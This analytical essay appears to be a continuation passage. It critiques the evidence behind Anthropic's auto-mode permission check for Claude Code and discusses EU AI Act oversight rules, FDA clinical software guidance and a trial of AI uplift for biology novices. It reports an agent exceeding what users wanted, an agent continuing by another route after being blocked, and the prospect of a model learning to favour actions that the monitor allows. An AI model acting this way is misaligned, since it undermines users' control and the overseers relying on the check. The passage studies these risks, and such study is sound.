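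It isn't clear who the participants were. Anthropic calls them "professional testers", but they are "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, reproduced in Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This matters because people who rarely use a command line might not recognise a dangerous command even if they read it.

The check's task may also have been easier than it is in practice. In a March test by Anthropic, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

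A real user who asks the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), for example, knows whether she meant only the copies on her own computer or also the ones her colleagues use. A tester doing an assigned task on someone else's project has much less idea of what the owner would want, so the experiment removed much of the knowledge that gives real users an advantage over the automated check.

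### A game in which players knew to look for threats

People caught a much higher share of threats in a browser game where they approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, published on scalex.dev by the game's creator, analyses over 40,000 plays. The average player caught 66.3% of the threats. Players caught 88% of obviously destructive commands, about the same as the automated check's overall rate in Anthropic's experiment.

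The game had no real stakes either, so a lack of stakes can't fully explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly. But players knew there would be threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats, whereas a tester saw only one in a whole session. The studies of visual search found that people miss rare targets more often. The two sets of commands also differed. The comparison suggests that many people can recognise a dangerous command when they are looking for one, and that Anthropic's experiment mostly measured whether the testers were looking.

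About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked a routine command to clear out old build files 45% of the time. They missed 52.5% of threats when the danger showed only in the log above the prompt, not in the command itself, compared with 28.4% of similar threats.

This last result suggests that the design of the prompt matters, and an experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, supports that. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Four groups saw different prompts:

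| Prompt | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Each group had only 20 people, Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister the analysis, and the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Still, people approved far fewer malicious requests when the prompt contained the evidence they needed. The 13.6% therefore applies to one kind of prompt and one set of working conditions, and is weak evidence of how well people could review commands with a better prompt. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, compared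 them with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

Better prompts take longer to read, though, and a programmer who sees hundreds of them a day won't spend half a minute on each.

### One dangerous command per person

Testing each person once keeps anyone from becoming suspicious after catching an earlier command. It also keeps one careless tester from contributing 40 results, as a radiologist could in Dratsch's experiment.

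But one decision per tester doesn't show whether some testers are more careful than others. The 143 who denied the command might deny nearly every dangerous command, or every tester might catch about one in seven. In the first case, auto mode would have been slightly worse for those 143, because it allowed six of the commands they denied (4%). In the second, almost nobody would be better off without auto mode. Showing each tester two or three dangerous commands, spread over several sessions, would help distinguish these possibilities.

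The same problem affects the fall in the human blocking rate during a session. Anthropic reports that testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. They are comparable if Anthropic chose at random when to show the command, but the announcement doesn't say how it chose. If people who click quickly reach 50 prompts more often, the late group would contain more of them, and some of the fall would come from that difference rather than from growing fatigue.

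The late group must also have been fairly small. If the denial rate was never above 17%, the overall rate of 13.6% means that at most about 28% of testers saw the command after 50 prompts. The 5% rate would then come from no more than about 300 people, of whom about 15 denied the command.

The announcement also omits the number of different commands. If the vendor reused the same 20 across testers, the check's 89% would be based on only 20 distinct cases, however many people saw each one.

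### Needless blocks

Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands the testers and the check stopped in the experiment, but not how many safe ones they refused, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this measure.

The best figure for the check comes from March, when it needlessly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions in employees' real sessions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous and the check caught 89% of those, then in 10,000 actions it would stop about nine of the ten dangerous ones and 40 safe ones. Anthropic says that a needless block leads to a single retry and that the agent usually finds another way, so this many needless blocks may be acceptable.

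One customer, Gusto, saw at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But if the check blocks 0.4% of safe actions, sessions with 26 safe actions each would see a block about 10% of the time, even if the agent never did anything dangerous. Someone would have to examine the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

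The human side is no clearer. Users refuse about 3% of prompts, and nobody has reported what share of those refusals was necessary.

### Errors that respond to the check

A fixed set of test commands can't show how an agent responds to a block. When the check blocks an action, Claude tries another approach, which may be safe or may be the same mistake in a form that the check allows. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, one interviewee described refusing several requests, watching the agent continue by another route, and being unable to tell whether it still respected the boundary. Whether the session ended without harm would be a better outcome measure than the share of commands blocked.

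Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw. The unseen set is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the attacks Anthropic knew about, but it doesn't show how the check would do against attackers who study the new version and adapt to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test using deliberately ambiguous cases, found that auto mode missed significantly more dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported in March.

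If Anthropic later trained a model with the check in place, the model could also learn, without anyone intending it, to favour actions that the check allows. The 89% figure therefore needs to be remeasured regularly as the agent and the check change.

### What people do besides catching commands

Stopping dangerous commands may be a small part of what users contribute. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they step in while an agent is working:

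| Reason for stepping in | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than they had asked for | 51% |
| It was about to change files it shouldn't touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

The top three are problems that a check for dangerous actions isn't designed to catch. For example, an agent can spend an hour building the wrong feature without running a risky command.

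Users might still make these interventions without the prompts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission requests, so they seem to use their judgement more when they are asked about something they care about. They can also interrupt an agent at any time. But a prompt makes a user stop and see what the agent is doing, and some users may notice a misunderstanding only because of it. To find out, researchers would have to compare the finished work of people with and without prompts, including how much they had to redo. The announcement doesn't include such a comparison.

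### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

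Unlike the testers' work, these sessions involved projects with real stakes, but they weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have been more experienced or doing different kinds of work. The announcement doesn't describe any adjustment for such differences. It also doesn't say whether the rating model could detect which mode a session had used, or whether people checked its ratings.

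Measuring harm only among flagged sessions can also make one mode look safer than another that is equally dangerous. Suppose that each mode has 1,000 sessions, six of which involve serious harm, and that the safety systems flag all the harmful ones. If they also flag 94 harmless manual sessions and 244 harmless auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer, the harm rate among flagged sessions is 6% (6 in 100) for manual mode and 2.4% (6 in 250) for auto mode. Measuring serious harm as a share of *all* sessions would avoid this.

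Anthropic could have obtained a much stronger comparison by introducing the change for a random half of users on 14 August and for the rest a month later. Instead, it staged the change by type of plan, and companies on Enterprise plans differ from individual subscribers in many other ways.

### What Anthropic has published about the experiment

Anthropic does not appear to have published a protocol, a registration or data for the human study, and there is no sign of an outside review. The announcement does not name the vendor, list the commands or say whether any testers were excluded. The outside tests it cites, by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, examined how well the automated systems resist attacks, not how people behave.

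The published counts are consistent with one another, and the unpublished records don't make the result wrong. But without those records, readers can't check how dangerous the commands looked, or whether Anthropic ran other versions of the experiment. Anthropic doesn't need to withhold them to protect customers' data, because the testers worked in a specially built environment. A file with one row per tester, giving the command, its position in the session and both decisions, would be enough to answer most questions about the experiment.

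### The case for the change and the replies to it

Anthropic's best argument is that auto mode should be compared with how people actually use permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and Anthropic considers many of these rules practically equivalent to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For people who work this way, auto mode adds a review where there was none, and it suspends their broadest rules while it is on.

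Independent evidence supports this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not significantly less likely to approve actions this way. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a company shouldn't assume that a user who keeps clicking "allow" wants the same decision every time.

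Anthropic also points out that users approve 97% of prompts, but this rate doesn't by itself show that they review carelessly. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

The argument is also less convincing for some of the people the change affected. Users who had set their own default, including any who had chosen to skip all checks, kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch. Anthropic automatically moved only users who had never changed the original setting. Many of them had probably written broad rules and so gained a check, but others may have been reading their approval prompts. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

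Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. He calls for more independent confirmation of a separate claim, that auto mode protects against malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm. scalex.dev also supports the change but recommends better isolation and fewer permissions for agents. Both proposals would limit the damage from whatever the user and the check miss.

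Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers depend on) themselves, even though it reported a human catch rate of only 13.6%. This advice makes sense if people do much better when they deliberately examine one important change than when they are clicking through their fiftieth prompt. The browser game suggests they might, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test this.

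The documentation also recommends manual mode for unfamiliar code. That advice is more doubtful, because the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed tended to trust the agent when they didn't know a subject well enough to judge its work.

### Adding a check, removing the person and loosening the check

The testers' results could support three different decisions about safeguards, and each needs its own evidence.

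Adding an automated check to human approval needs the least evidence. The check has to catch dangerous actions that people miss without blocking too many safe ones. Even if everyone stopped reading approval prompts once it was running, the check alone would have stopped 937 commands in the experiment, compared with 143 for the testers alone. For human approval alone to stop more, real users would have to be far more careful than the testers, or the check far worse in practice. The main danger is that users who relax because a check is running may also stop reading the actions it doesn't review, which in the March version included edits inside the project folder.

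Before removing human approval, developers need evidence of what people still add once the automated check is in place. The relevant comparison is therefore between the check with people (89.6%) and the check alone (89.0%), not between people alone (13.6%) and the check alone. In the experiment, people stopped six dangerous commands that the check missed, or about one in every 175 dangerous commands. If we assume that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds, users would spend about 244 hours on prompts for each extra command they stopped. With only six cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 110 to 660 hours. That is a poor use of time if the command would have deleted a scratch file, but perhaps not if it would have deleted a company's only copy of its customer records. Anthropic would need to know how serious those six commands were, how often real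 users catch what the check misses, and what else users contribute when a prompt makes them stop.

A company can automate the approval of some actions and ask a person about the rest. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built before auto mode existed. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person. As in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the best division depends on whether the model or the person does better on each kind of case. To measure that, a company has to have people judge the cases it plans to send them.

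Loosening an automated check on the grounds that people verify well requires the most evidence, because people then have to catch whatever the weaker check lets through. Suppose a company relaxed a check from catching 89% of dangerous commands to catching 70%. For the check and users together to keep catching 89.6%, users would have to catch about 65% of the dangerous commands the check missed. In the browser game, players caught about 65% of threats when they had been warned and a third of the commands were dangerous. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 5% of the commands that the check missed.

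A company that wanted to loosen its check would therefore need to show that its own users reach the required rate in ordinary work, including late in long sessions and when dangerous commands are rare. It would also need to measure the rate after the change, because people would judge a different mix of commands under a weaker check. It could start with a small random group of users and actions that they can undo.

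## Law, medical regulation and biological risk: other rules built on findings about people

Findings about people also affect rules outside software development. The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the concept to decide which medical software to regulate. AI companies deciding how to guard against biological misuse can draw on a trial that tested whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory.

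### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that they know of no other EU provision that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

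Article 26(2) separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should still have to make overseers aware of it, to the extent that deployers control its causes.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

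Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize the Act for giving the duty to providers, who control only some of the causes of automation bias. A provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each overseer handles and whether overseers are held accountable for mistakes. Providers may also treat the duty as only a requirement to give notice. In Skitka's flight simulator, the word "Verify" beside every instruction had no detectable effect on errors, so a notice alone may achieve little.

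Article 14 also mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, which gives providers a reason to make overseers reject more of the AI's output, whether it is right or wrong. In signal detection terms, that changes the overseers' criterion without improving their sensitivity. The deployer and the people affected by its decisions would lose the benefit of the good advice that overseers rejected.

### Proving a breach

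A provider that breaches Article 14 can face a substantial fine, but awareness is hard to prove because it is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that oversight has to be effective, so a provider can't comply just by issuing a warning. They also argue that evidence of automation bias could help to prove a breach, but a single decision will rarely provide that evidence.

In the simulated consultations by Cusacovich and colleagues, doctors matched 57% of the copilot's wrong suggestions when they could see them and 40% when they couldn't. If those rates were exact, about seven in ten of the doctors who repeated a wrong suggestion they had seen would have made the same mistake without seeing it. A court considering one of those doctors' cases would have to conclude that the AI's advice probably made no difference, even though it clearly led the group to make more of these mistakes.

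It may also be unclear whether the overseer made a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider considers its hiring software fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the ratio is 75%, below the provider's threshold. But EU discrimination law relies less on such statistics, so an overseer who accepts these selections hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

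Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is currently the only practical way to prove automation bias. Experts could examine what overseers were told and how quickly they decided. A two-second approval is good evidence that nobody checked, but a slow approval doesn't show that the overseer checked well. Deployers could produce better evidence by adding test cases with known answers, such as old scans placed in a radiologist's queue.

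Before the Act was final, Walter (2023) argued that human oversight should be used only where it is proven to prevent harm in the case concerned. This would put the burden of proof on whoever relies on the overseer. The European Commission's 2021 draft already mentioned automation bias, so Walter overstated the complaint that the Act ignored human error in supervising AI.

### Professionals advised by a discriminatory AI

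In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play the part of applicants. The applicants did timed sums and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they paid back.

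The researchers then trained AI models to predict these results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The "fair" models ignored both characteristics.

Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. The researchers told the generic AI's users that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. All participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses.

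The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants overrode the fair AI to suit such preferences. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

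In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, so they did not follow it blindly. If following the advice meant choosing the applicant that the AI rated higher, choosing at random would have matched the advice half the time.

Awareness of automation bias might not have helped much here, because participants knew the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. They also had a financial reason to follow it. The generic models were about 92% accurate in the researchers' validation, and the fair ones about 85%. Participants interviewed afterwards put their company's interests above their view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. Clear rules on when to override the AI would address that conflict more directly than a warning about over-reliance.

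### Which medical software counts as a device

Under a US law from 2016, software that helps health professionals make decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. Criteria 1 and 2 concern its data and exclude software that analyses medical images or signals such as heart tracings. Criterion 3 requires the software to support or provide recommendations. Criterion 4 requires it to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

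FDA's nonbinding guidance explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The 2022 edition of *Clinical Decision Support Software* used automation bias mainly to explain Criterion 3. FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January with the current one, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which discusses automation bias under Criterion 4.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
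|---|---|---|
| Software for urgent decisions | a device | still a device |
| Software that gives a single recommendation | a device, partly because users may accept it without considering alternatives | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Software that gives a risk score | a device | FDA is lenient about some scores |

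FDA has therefore kept its argument about time, which is that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users can't adequately consider other information. For example, FDA is lenient about software that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from facts such as blood pressure and smoking, but it still regulates the same software as a device if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

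*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that FDA supports its concern with a single paper from 2004. FDA's reliance on one paper is a bigger problem than the paper's age, because researchers have now tested many doctors with wrong AI advice. FDA's argument is still plausible. When time is short, checking takes time away from treatment, so even a sensible doctor will check less.

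The change on single recommendations is harder to defend with evidence. The 2026 guidance no longer links them to automation bias in its discussion of Criteria 3 and 4, but FDA cites no research showing that the link was wrong. FDA's leniency applies when only one option is clinically appropriate, and the danger is greatest when the software wrongly presents an option as the only appropriate one. The doctor then sees one wrong answer and nothing to compare it with. Researchers could test this by planting the same error in a single recommendation for some doctors and in a list of options for others.

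Criterion 4 also concerns whether doctors can check the software's reasoning, not whether they do. In the life-support simulation, every operator could open the readings that proved the aid's diagnosis wrong, but most still followed it. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that their software meets the criterion. Such a test would be more informative if it included planted errors and a group of doctors working without the software.

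Lawyers largely agree on the scale of the revision. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says it is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that FDA issued them without first seeking public comment.

### Whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory

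AI companies and governments worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person acquire dangerous biological skills. They fear that people will gain too much from correct advice, whereas most of the experiments so far examined the harm from wrong advice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this concern with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

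Participants worked for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks related to such skills. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

The preregistered primary outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them. The difference was not significant, and two more successes in the AI group would have given that group the higher rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 0.24 to 2.62.

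After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. This suggests a modest benefit, but the pooled analysis was unplanned and its interval includes no benefit.

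### Why the result can't justify weaker safeguards on later models

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues planned it on the assumption that AI would raise the completion rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, and the observed effect was nowhere near that large. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

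A company that wants to relax a safeguard needs to show that any increase in risk is below a limit set in advance, and a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that. Suppose the limit were a doubling of the completion rate. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 460 people in each group, six times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase that large, even if AI had no effect.

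Later models could also help the same people much more if they made fewer mistakes. The models in the trial often gave wrong technical details, which beginners would struggle to recognise. Users may improve too, since participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never showed it an image. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

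The trial could make AI seem more dangerous than it would be elsewhere, partly because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But these conditions don't make the estimate for a newer model any more certain.

Developers describe their safety tests in *system cards*, which they publish with new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model did not cross its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A trial of beginners with models from 2025 can't show whether either judgement is right, because a well-resourced group can hire people who already know how to do the work and can spot the AI's mistakes.

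Such a trial is more useful to developers as a check on their other evidence. Hong and colleagues found that models with high scores on biology tests gave beginners only modest help, so those scores may overstate what beginners can do with AI. But the gap between test scores and practical help may differ for a developer's next model. The developer could repeat a shorter version of the trial with each major model and plan in advance to measure the share of steps completed, so that the result wouldn't depend on the few people who finish.

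### Who has to prove what

| Decision | What needs to be shown | Who has to show it | If the evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with Article 14 | overseers can stay aware of automation bias | the provider, but whoever alleges a breach has to prove it | a breach may go unpunished |
| Exempting medical software | professionals can review the basis for its advice | the developer | the software remains a device |
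| Relaxing a biological safeguard | the added risk is acceptable | the developer, usually by its own standard | the developer decides how cautious to be |

The FDA's rule has the clearest default, because software that fails any of the criteria stays regulated. But the exemption relies on people to catch mistakes in software that the FDA doesn't review as a device. Granting it is therefore like loosening a coding tool's automated check because people verify the code well, which is the decision that needs the most evidence. The FDA requires much less evidence, since a developer can qualify without measuring how many errors doctors catch.

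Article 14 adds human oversight to the provider's other duties, so the requirement can be justified with less evidence that people are reliable. It becomes risky if a company accepts a less accurate or less fair system because a person is overseeing it, and the Joint Research Centre's experiment is direct evidence against doing so.

For biological safeguards, the developer often chooses the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. It also benefits commercially from a less restricted product. Outside trials reduce this conflict of interest but may not remove it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues and had a representative on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design. The people who would suffer from a wrong decision have no say in the threshold, so a developer that wants to relax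 a safeguard should at least publish, before it sees the results, the largest increase in risk it would accept.
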